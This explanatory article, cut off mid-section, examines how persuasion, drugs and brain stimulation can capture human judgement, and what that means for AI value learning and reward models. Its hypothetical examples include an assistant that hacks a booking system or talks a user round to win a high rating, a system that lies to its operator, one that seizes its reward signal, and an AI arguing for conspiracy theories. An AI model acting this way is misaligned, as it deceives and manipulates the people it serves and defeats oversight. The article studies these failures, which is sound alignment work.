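# Manipulated happiness and endorsement: how human judgement can be captured, and what that means for learning human values

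## Human judgements as the source of an AI system's values

Value learning is any process by which an AI system infers what people want or value from their behaviour, ratings or statements. Chatbot developers routinely use it by showing people pairs of answers, asking which is better, and training the system towards the kind of answer that people choose. The judge is the person whose approval, rating or choice serves as evidence of what is good. Persuasion, a drug, an electrode in the brain or an attractive picture of the future can make a judge approve of something they would earlier have rejected. The system that learns from the approval may itself cause this change.

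### Why designers learn values instead of writing them down

A goal that is easy to state leaves out most of what people care about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very capable system told to rid a human body of cancer cells without harming the patient. That task does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Programmers could keep adding prohibitions, but Soares argues that each one blocks only one method, and the system will maximise the same quantity by the nearest method still allowed. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why the results tend to be extreme. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the solution will often set the other *n* − *k* to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

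The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars, which Dragan (2024) discusses from her own work in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, but sometimes anyone would want the car to do it, and an engineer has to get the car to recognise those situations. Dragan says her field used to pretend that it would simply be given a perfect reward function (a measure of how well a system is doing), and has since turned to learning one from people.

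Soares compares learning human values with recognising cats. Nobody can write down a criterion that picks out cats in a video, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar comparison with machine translation, where programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language overtook rule-based programs. He also notes a circular problem, because learning human values takes powerful AI, and powerful AI needs knowledge of human values to behave ethically.

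### Where the evidence comes from

An ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function and works out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) addressed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is the problem of recovering the reward function from observed behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner assumes that an expert acts to maximise some unknown reward, and looks for a reward function whose best policy reproduces the expert's behaviour. Many reward functions meet this condition. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore add criteria to choose among the candidates.

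Reward models start from comparisons. A judge sees two answers, A and B, and picks one; after many such choices a program fits a function *r* that gives higher numbers to the winners. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that the judge prefers A is

exp *r*(A) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance of winning. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers to which *r* gives high numbers.

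Behaviour and comparisons show what people are like now, but some designers would prefer to know what people would want on reflection. Soares considers a system that uses a model of its operator to predict what the operator would decide if they knew everything the system knows, or had considered many moral arguments. One philosophical model for this is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements fit together after mutual adjustment. In 2015 Soares could point only to an informal proposal for such a system and to some work on toy models.

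Evidence about a person's values is incomplete, whatever its source. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives two reasons: any given behaviour is consistent with many different sets of values, and people manage to communicate only some of their values. A system has to guess the rest, which is hard because human values do not seem to reduce to a few simple principles.

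### Evidence and target

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in Amara's transcript of *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, calls spelling out everything people care about in a programming language "beyond hopeless". He would instead have the AI learn what people value, and be motivated either to pursue those values or to do whatever it predicts people would approve of. Most of the problems with captured judgement arise because what people would approve of can differ from what they value.

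Let *V* be how good an outcome *x* is by the judge's own values. The judge's stated judgement *J* depends on *x*, but also on what they believe about *x* and on the values and feelings they have at the moment of judging. A system that uses *J* as evidence estimates *V* from *J* and from how *J* came about. If the system has lied to the judge, a rating of ten out of ten is almost no evidence about *V*. A system that has *J* as its target chooses the action it predicts will produce the highest *J*, so it counts a ten in full even if the ten was the result of a lie.

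Training with a reward model uses human judgements both as evidence and as a target. Developers gather comparisons as evidence, then train the system to maximise the predicted judgement. Soares argues that if the target is a live reward signal under the user's control, a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control over the signal. He concludes that the goals of such a system must refer to outcomes in the world and not to what it observes. Using judgements as evidence is safer but can still fail, because the inference is only as good as the system's model of how people form judgements, and because some learning processes let the learner influence the evidence it will later receive.

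The general problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Suppose a judgement *J* equals *V* + *E*, where *V* is the value of the outcome and *E* is everything else that affects the judgement. As long as nobody is trying to raise *J*, *E* may be small noise. A search for actions with high *J* finds those with high *E* as well as those with high *V*, and if *E* is easier to raise, most of the gain comes from *E*. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the everyday example of clicks and watch time, which are easy to count but often leave out well-being or work against it. Dragan adds a mechanism that requires no ill will or trickery. A little persuasion helps an assistant to teach, so judges approve of it in small amounts.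 The reward model then gives persuasion a positive weight, because its training data doesn't include the large amounts that the judges would have disliked.

### A misled judge and an altered judge

In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. The numbers below are invented. The assistant's score is the user's rating, from 0 to 10, minus a penalty for the action in the same units. The last column shows the rating the user would have given with full information and their original values, which does not affect the score.

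| What the assistant does | User's rating | Cost | Score | Informed rating, original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the restaurant is full | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Improves the outcome: watches for a cancellation and books it | 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Misleads the user: breaks into the booking system and replaces another guest's name | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Alters the user: talks them into wanting to eat elsewhere | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

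Three of the actions earn the same rating, so the assistant chooses the one with the lowest cost, which is breaking into the booking system. Suppose the restaurant then tightens its security and the cost of the break-in rises to 6. The break-in's score falls to 3, and the assistant switches to persuasion, which scores 7. The honest booking scores highest only when persuasion also costs more than 5. Conversely, an assistant too unskilled to hack or persuade would look entirely trustworthy, but it would stop acting that way as its skills improved, even if nobody changed its objective.

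The user who sees their name in the book and gives a 9 is a misled judge. Their values have not changed, and they approve because they believe something false about the outcome. Soares gives a starker case in which an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, reports that the friend is safe, and spends the savings on improving the operator's life. The operator may well prefer events as they see them.

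An altered judge approves because their values or feelings have changed. Soares also describes this danger. If a system's ratings of outcomes depend on its model of the operator, actions that make the operator's preferences easier to satisfy may score highly. He adds that a ban on influencing the operator would not work, since even a clarifying question influences them a little.

Learning the truth is enough to correct a misled judge. A user who finds out how the assistant got the restaurant table would withdraw the 9. An altered judge can know everything and still approve, so the last column of the table above depends on the choice to measure the persuaded user by their earlier values. The user is misled if the assistant persuaded them with lies about the other restaurant's food, and altered if it left them with a new taste, but persuasion often does some of each. *AI Alignment with Changing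 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does not separate the two in its mathematics. It uses a single variable for everything that affects a person's evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

### The machine told to make people smile

The best-known illustration began as a serious proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 he suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In his slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he already specified that the machine should value each person as a mother values every child, rather than maximise average happiness, which would reward it for killing unhappy people.

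Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a pleasure drug or a vast number of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy such a machine. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind would look beyond the signal and build a model of the world that connects happiness with family life, health, freedom and friends, much as a baby's attachment to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He added that he liked the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to drug her or replace her with a tape recording. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the objection contradictory because it supposed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

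In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that deciding whether a new kind of object counts as a smile is harder than telling two images apart, because it depends on values that the training examples do not contain. He added that even a perfect concept of a smile would not help. The machine would seem to work while it was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people, but it would later force faces into permanent smiles. Soares records that Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

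In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the system achieves the stated goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would reject. John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, follows Bostrom through several attempts to correct the instruction. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If it is forbidden to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes into their pleasure centres. Bostrom calls such scenarios "cartoon examples". They show what a given objective leaves out, but they don't predict in detail what a system would do.

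Events have partly borne Hibbard out on the question of stupidity. Dragan says she once worried that a robot told to tidy a room would not recognise that people care about a house of cards standing in it, and that Google's Gemini model now plainly does. She now worries about the training target, because developers still train systems to maximise a reward model built from human feedback rather than whatever the systems have learned about people's real wishes. Asking the system is not a dependable way around this either. In one of her examples, a language model was asked about giving people only the belief that they are happy when real improvement would be costly. It rejected the idea as fake when asked to explain its answer, but said yes when asked for only a yes or no. This single example from 2024 illustrates the difficulty but is not enough to measure it.

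### Apparent happiness, felt happiness, desire and endorsement

The successive repairs to the smile machine separate four things that usually go together. One is apparent happiness, the outward sign, such as a smile, a cheerful report or a high rating. The mannequins show it but feel nothing, and a person whose muscles are paralysed into a smile shows it but may be terrified. Another is felt happiness, the experience itself, which a drug or an electrode might produce. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the normal causal chain, in which events in the world make people happy and happiness makes them smile. A machine can intervene at the face or at the brain chemistry, and in both cases the result no longer depends on events in the world.

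Desire moves a person to act, but it can differ from what makes them happy and from what they approve of. Dragan mentions someone with an addiction who would ideally like to be rid of it, but whose feedback in the moment favours an assistant that feeds it. Endorsement is a person's considered approval of a state of affairs or of their own desires, and this person does not endorse their desire. Aiming for endorsement is not necessarily safe either, because an AI system can influence what a person endorses. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, which maximises her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so it supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses the influence, though her earlier self might have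 found the outcome horrifying.

Different sources of evidence about human values bear on desire, apparent happiness or endorsement, but none records felt happiness directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers desire from behaviour. It usually assumes that people act optimally for what they value, so an addict's behaviour counts as evidence that the drug is valuable. Ratings and comparisons are outward signs, so they show apparent happiness. Whether they also indicate felt happiness or endorsement depends on what the judge is asked and how long the judge thinks about it. Predictions of what people would want on reflection aim at endorsement, but nobody observes the reflection itself, only the system's forecast of it. Hibbard's 2004 revision, which Yudkowsky also reports, shows how easily an outward sign can replace the inner state a system is meant to target. In that revision, expressions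 of human agreement were to correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

Influence can capture a person's judgement in at least three ways. Direct action on the brain's reward system can produce pleasure or craving that no longer depends on how the person's life is going. Persuasion uses words and images to change what people believe or care about, with or without giving good reasons. Enthusiasm for an imagined future can lead people to approve of it before anyone has lived in it, including when someone has designed that future to win their approval.

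## Wireheading in humans: when feeling good takes over what a person wants

Wireheading is getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal, in a brain or a machine, instead of on the things the signal normally tracks. In people, the usual means are drugs and electrodes. Either can change what a person wants, how happy they feel, or what they endorse, without changing the other two.

### Rats that worked for an electric current

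James Olds, an American psychologist, came across the effect while testing a rat that had an electrode in its brain. According to a memoir of him in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he let the rat roam an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported further tests in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can press a lever for a reward. Rats learned to press the lever when the only reward was a pulse of current to the septal area, deep in the forebrain, or to certain other regions.

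According to a Macmillan textbook figure, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed a lever as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest. The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was. In one early experiment, researchers placed 76 electrodes at roughly random points in the midbrain and forebrain. At 36 of these points the rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 it had no motivational effect.

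Olds titled a 1956 article "Pleasure centers in the brain". Lever presses alone do not justify the name, because they show only that a rat will work for the current, and a rat cannot describe how the current feels. Human patients can, and an early report, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two who could switch on the current in their own brains and who stimulated some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

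### "Wanting" and "liking"

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain such behaviour by distinguishing "liking" from "wanting". "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives. "Wanting", which they also call incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or a cue for it, on behaviour. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses the quotation marks to show that both processes can occur without the person being aware of them. Wanting without quotation marks is ordinary conscious desire, such as the desire to finish a degree or give up smoking.

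*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the failed prediction that led to the distinction. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, produced pleasure. Berridge's experiments measured pleasure by facial reactions, since rats, like babies and apes, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, blocking it should have reduced the lip-licking, but it didn't. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the taste, and gaped at it after being trained to avoid it. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the animals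 pursued food more eagerly but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

Later studies of people, in the 2000s, found that suppressing dopamine lowered how much they said they wanted rewards, including drugs, without lowering how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

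The experiment most relevant to learning from choices let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. On one day, the first button delivered salt water and the second delivered a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very small dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo.

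Robinson and Berridge based their theory of addiction on this distinction. In vulnerable people, repeated intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues. "Wanting" then grows and can stay high for months or years after the last dose, whether the pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, without expecting to enjoy the drug much, and often despite a sincere desire to quit. The theory applies to only a minority of users. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of those prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use.

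The measures of "liking" are a weak point in this evidence. A rat's lip-licking shows only apparent happiness, and nobody can check it against what the rat feels. Human ratings have the same limit, and Berridge himself argues against treating them as a gold standard. In an experiment he describes, thirsty participants were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, while those shown angry faces poured, drank and offered less. The case for separating "wanting" from "liking" therefore depends on agreement between two imperfect measures, facial reactions in animals and ratings in people.

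Wanting and liking go together fairly often, though not always. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* concludes that changing dopamine levels does not *reliably* shift "liking" in animals or humans, which is weaker than finding that it never does. Some prominent addiction researchers still write as if a fall in dopamine dulled pleasure. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that evolution needed to specify each reward only once, as a goal, and that the same specification makes an animal work for the reward and produces the emotion when the reward comes. On this view the dissociation is only "apparent", and incentive salience describes a learned approach to cues. If Rolls is right, ordinary deliberate choices are better evidence of enjoyment than Robinson and Berridge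 would allow. But he also accepts that learned cue effects can influence deliberate actions and contribute to addiction, so both sides expect choice to become a poor guide to pleasure in the cases that matter here.

### The patient who could not leave the dial alone

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and run wires to a battery under the skin. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and, less often, obsessive-compulsive disorder, depression and pain. Some patients can adjust the current themselves.

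*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest at 75% of the maximum with short bursts at full power. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. She continued even during episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Portenoy et al. also measured weakness and loss of feeling on her left side during stimulation, worse verbal performance, and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. A Mind Hacks blog post, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008),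 quotes the case report at length.

The stimulation gave her pleasure at first, so her case does not show "wanting" without any "liking". But over the last two years of the account, her compulsive use was accompanied by frequent anxiety, a sense of unreality about herself and almost complete inactivity, yet she still felt the urge to press. She did not consistently endorse using the stimulator. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she demanded it back after a short break, and whoever held it had no obvious way to honour both requests.

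Most of the time, nobody had to decide which request to follow, because she controlled the dial herself. A system that learned only from her behaviour would have registered thousands of choices in favour of more current and very few against. Her history makes it harder to say how much of her behaviour the electrode caused. Gizmodo reports that she was an alcoholic and had taken more than the recommended dose of her opioid painkillers, so she may have been unusually prone to compulsive use of anything rewarding.

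### The patient who asked to be a little happier

Electrical stimulation near the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, can change mood within moments. *What's in a "smile?"* reports that stimulating either side of one patient's brain produced euphoria and a half smile on the opposite side of the face, both of which stopped when the current stopped.

A German patient later asked his doctors for such an effect outright. He was 33 and had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik, who reset the device after a battery change, discussed the case with two colleagues in a 2012 paper called "How Happy Is Too Happy?". Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives the patient's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 as Synofzik turned up the voltage:

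| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | little effect |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | some improvement |
| 3 volts | about normal | about normal | the setting they agreed on |
| 4 volts | 10 | none | "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 volts | not given | 7 | "fantastic but a bit too much" |

The next day, before going home on 3 volts, the patient asked for more. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the weeks to come. At 4 volts, euphoria would clearly have altered his judgement, but he made this request a day after the euphoria had passed, when he felt more or less normal. He was still under stimulation, however, and remembered what 4 volts felt like. Nobody asked him with the current off, and his answer then might have meant little, since his illness would have returned.

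Synofzik refused. He told the patient that people should leave room for natural swings of mood, so that good events can feel good. In their paper, he and his colleagues argued that doctors have no obligation to exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants it, and that patients don't set their own heart pacemakers either. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the patient and that the treatment was expensive (about $20,000 for the device and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care), but they did not claim that raising someone's happiness this way is wrong in itself. The doctors thus followed a professional standard of what counts as treatment, rather than the patient's euphoric rating or his calmer request. The patient gave in and came to a few check-ups at most before the clinic lost track of him.

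Frank points out that the comparison with pacemakers is weak, because everyone knows something about their own mood, while few people know how their heart should beat. The risk of overshooting is a better reason for the refusal. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man whose stimulation brought on hypomania, a milder form of mania. His symptoms worsened at 3 volts or more and subsided at 1 volt. The German patient was close to normal at 3 volts, so a setting that is safe for one person may be too high for another.

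Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, draws the same line between treatment and enhancement. She told Frank that she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaves the rest to them, and she predicted that stimulating the reward system would produce people who keep demanding more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a nerve tract in that system called the medial forebrain bundle, answered that he had never seen hypomania in patients with electrodes there. At worst, too much current gave them a tingling feeling, like having drunk too much coffee.

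### The patient who chose mania with the current off

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who faced a more painful choice, between being able to move and being able to think clearly. For three years he had had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. The stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic. He became grandiose and chaotic, ran up serious debts, and in his doctors' view lost the capacity to make his own decisions. When they changed the settings, his insight returned, but his body seized up so badly that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the margin between enough stimulation to let him move and enough to make him manic had narrowed as the disease progressed.

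He could therefore live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or on a chronic psychiatric ward with a working body and a manic mind. His doctors relied on the choice he made with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose to be stimulated, despite the mania, and was admitted to a psychiatric hospital under legal commitment, as he wished.

Of the three cases, this is the best one for saying that a person endorsed an altered state, because he approved of it while he was not in it. But he accepted the mania in order to be able to move, which doesn't show that he valued it. He also made the choice while bedridden, which heavily influences judgement. His doctors had good reason to prefer the judgement he made without stimulation, but that judgement was not neutral either. Leentjens and colleagues observed that existing ethical views of competence did not account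 for treatments that can switch competence itself on and off.

### The experience machine

These patients differed over whether they wanted their altered states. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered whether such a state would be good for someone who did want it. He imagined a machine that can give a person any experience they like. Someone floating in its tank, with electrodes attached to the brain, would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it was happening. Nozick asked readers whether they would choose their experiences in advance and plug in for life, and told them to ignore practical matters such as who would run the machines.

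The argument that philosophers usually draw from this has four premises:

1. If only experience matters to how well a life goes, then a life in the machine with better experiences is a better life for the person living it.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in.
3. They refuse because they judge that life in the machine would be worse for them, and not from fear, habit, duty to others or doubts about the technology.
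4. That judgement is good evidence about what makes a life go well.

So something besides experience matters. Nozick suggested that people want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could make.

Felipe De Brigard tested the third premise in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their life so far had been a simulation, and that they could stay in it or leave. When the story gave no details about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 87% when they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared above all about contact with reality, most should have left in every version. De Brigard concluded that status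 quo bias, a preference for the life one already has, could explain much of the usual refusal.

His figures weaken the argument but don't reverse it. Status quo bias should also keep people inside the machine, as should attachment to the friends and family they know there, yet about half of the students said they would leave for an outside life they knew nothing about. Curiosity or a dislike of deception could explain some of those answers. Students who imagine an odd scenario for a few minutes may also be poor at predicting what they would do.

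Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person who lives it, usually dispute the fourth premise. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), argues that people come to desire real achievements and real friends because pursuing them has generally made them happy. The desire persists even when it no longer leads to happiness, as in the case of the machine. Someone who refuses to plug in reports this desire accurately, but the desire does not show that the machine would be bad for them. On this view, a wireheaded life might be a good one, and the reluctance of people who have never tried it would be weak evidence against it.

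Opponents can answer that evolution also shaped pleasure for other purposes, so the same kind of explanation undermines people's trust in pleasure. A hedonist may reply that the goodness of pleasure is apparent in the feeling itself. No experiment on humans or rats settles this disagreement. But hedonism values "liking" rather than "wanting", so a hedonist has no reason to praise the last years of the woman with the thalamic electrode, who wanted the current and was anxious and inactive. The German patient at 4 volts is a much better candidate, provided that the feeling lasted and did not wreck the rest of his life. Synofzik and his colleagues found that the evidence for this was missing.

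### What choices and reports are worth as evidence

For value learning the first consequence concerns choices. The strength of a choice as evidence of liking depends on how much more often people choose things they like than things they do not:

odds(likes it, given the choice) = prior odds × P(chooses it | likes it) / P(chooses it | does not like it).

Suppose someone chooses a dish 80% of the time if they like it and 20% of the time if they do not (the numbers are invented). Starting from a 50% chance that they like it, one such choice raises the probability to 80%. Now suppose a drug or an electrode makes them choose it 90% of the time if they like it and 80% of the time if they do not. The same choice then raises the probability only to 53%. Repeated choices add little evidence if the same persistent cause drives them all. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form would infer enormous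 value from 5,000 presses an hour. A system able to create the craving itself, for example by forcing heroin on someone, could then count the resulting demand as evidence that it had served them well.

Reports need a similar correction, though for a different reason. A rating of 10 at 4 volts is fairly good evidence of how the patient felt at that moment, but poor evidence of whether he would have approved of the state beforehand, since the current would probably have raised the rating whatever his earlier values were. His request the next day deserves more weight, and the Parkinson's patient's choice without stimulation deserves still more as evidence of what he valued when lucid. A learner can make these distinctions only if it has information about the person's state and some model of how that state affects judgement. Whether the earlier values should prevail over the later ones is a separate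 moral question.

The inference about choice and enjoyment has more support than the one about reports. Many experiments in animals and people bear on the gap between what they choose and what they enjoy, though researchers dispute its mechanism. The inference about reports rests on a handful of patients with serious illnesses, electrodes in different places and, in one case, a history of addiction. These cases are enough to refute the assumption that a person's approval under stimulation always reflects the judgement of the person they were before, but they cannot show how often it fails to, because doctors wrote them up for being unusual. When researchers followed 20 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder through a year of stimulation in and around the nucleus accumbens, symptoms fell by a third on average and tests found no effect on personality traits. A learner that discarded everything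 such patients said during stimulation would mostly be ignoring people who had become less ill.

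## How far persuasion can change what people believe and value

Persuasion can change beliefs, attitudes or values, and researchers have much more evidence about the first two than about the third. A belief is about how things are, for example that rent caps reduce building. An attitude is a stance for or against one thing, such as a proposed rent cap. A value is a general standard applied to many things, such as putting fairness before growth. We can't tell from a change of attitude alone whether a change in beliefs or in values caused it. Someone may stop supporting the rent cap because they learned something about housing, or were misled about it, while still caring about fairness as much as before.

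### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for a different one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two female faces and then explained their choice with the picture in hand. In three of the 15 trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

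Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper on it stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements, such as ones with "permitted" in place of "forbidden". Their original ratings now expressed the opposite opinions, and the experimenters asked them to read the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

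Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants accepted reversals even of strong views. The average accepted reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the 9-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

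People defended reversed principles about as readily as reversed opinions on the news, and those principles are as close as the experiment comes to deeper values. But someone who defends a principle for a minute in a park has not necessarily adopted it, and Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether any of the new positions would have lasted. The researchers considered whether the original answers were not real attitudes, or whether the rating scale failed to capture them. They were reluctant to accept either explanation, since the first would mean that half of Swedes have no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day, and the second would discredit most other surveys too. A value-learning system that checked people's ratings by asking for their reasons would often have received coherent reasons for the wrong rating.

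### What remained after a week

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants whose average age was in the early twenties, people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet. The app then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, and participants went over four answers, including those two, with an experimenter. Half only confirmed each answer, and the others also gave reasons for it. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, and only then learned that their answers had been changed.

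Participants left about half of the alterations uncorrected. A few minutes later, 73% of their ratings in those cases in the first experiment, and 67% in the second, were on the opposite side from their original answer. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. For answers the app had not altered, between 11% and 17% of ratings switched sides.

These figures exaggerate the effect, because people who accepted an alteration had been less confident of their view to begin with. A fairer test compares all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones, since the app chose at random which to alter. On this comparison, the false record moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

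Strandberg and colleagues also concluded that people partly persuade themselves when they give reasons. When people accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it shifted about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. However, people who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so the people who accepted them in each group may have differed from the start. Across all altered answers, accepted or corrected, the gap was only about 3 points and not statistically significant. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not shift further.

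Other experiments have given different results on how long the changes last and how often people notice the manipulation. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used faces instead of politics and, according to Strandberg and colleagues, found a change in preference that had disappeared a week later. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12% of the alterations in one experiment and 41% in another. One possible reason for the difference is that the first experiment used a paper form, and people do not expect ink on paper to change, while the second used a computer, which they know can malfunction.

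The participants in these experiments were at first misled about their own earlier answers. A week later, some of them had a different attitude, even though nobody had given them an argument for it. An AI assistant that records a user's preferences and reads them back could accidentally cause the same kind of change if the record is wrong.

### Arguing with an AI about conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" in *Science*. After a conversation with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they held, people believed it less, and the effect was still present two months later. This seemed to count against the common view that such beliefs serve psychological needs and that evidence can't change them.

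*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) repeated the result and also tested whether AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, average belief started at 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had almost the same effects. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so on average arguing for the truth gave the AI little or no advantage. But large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more,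 compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative.

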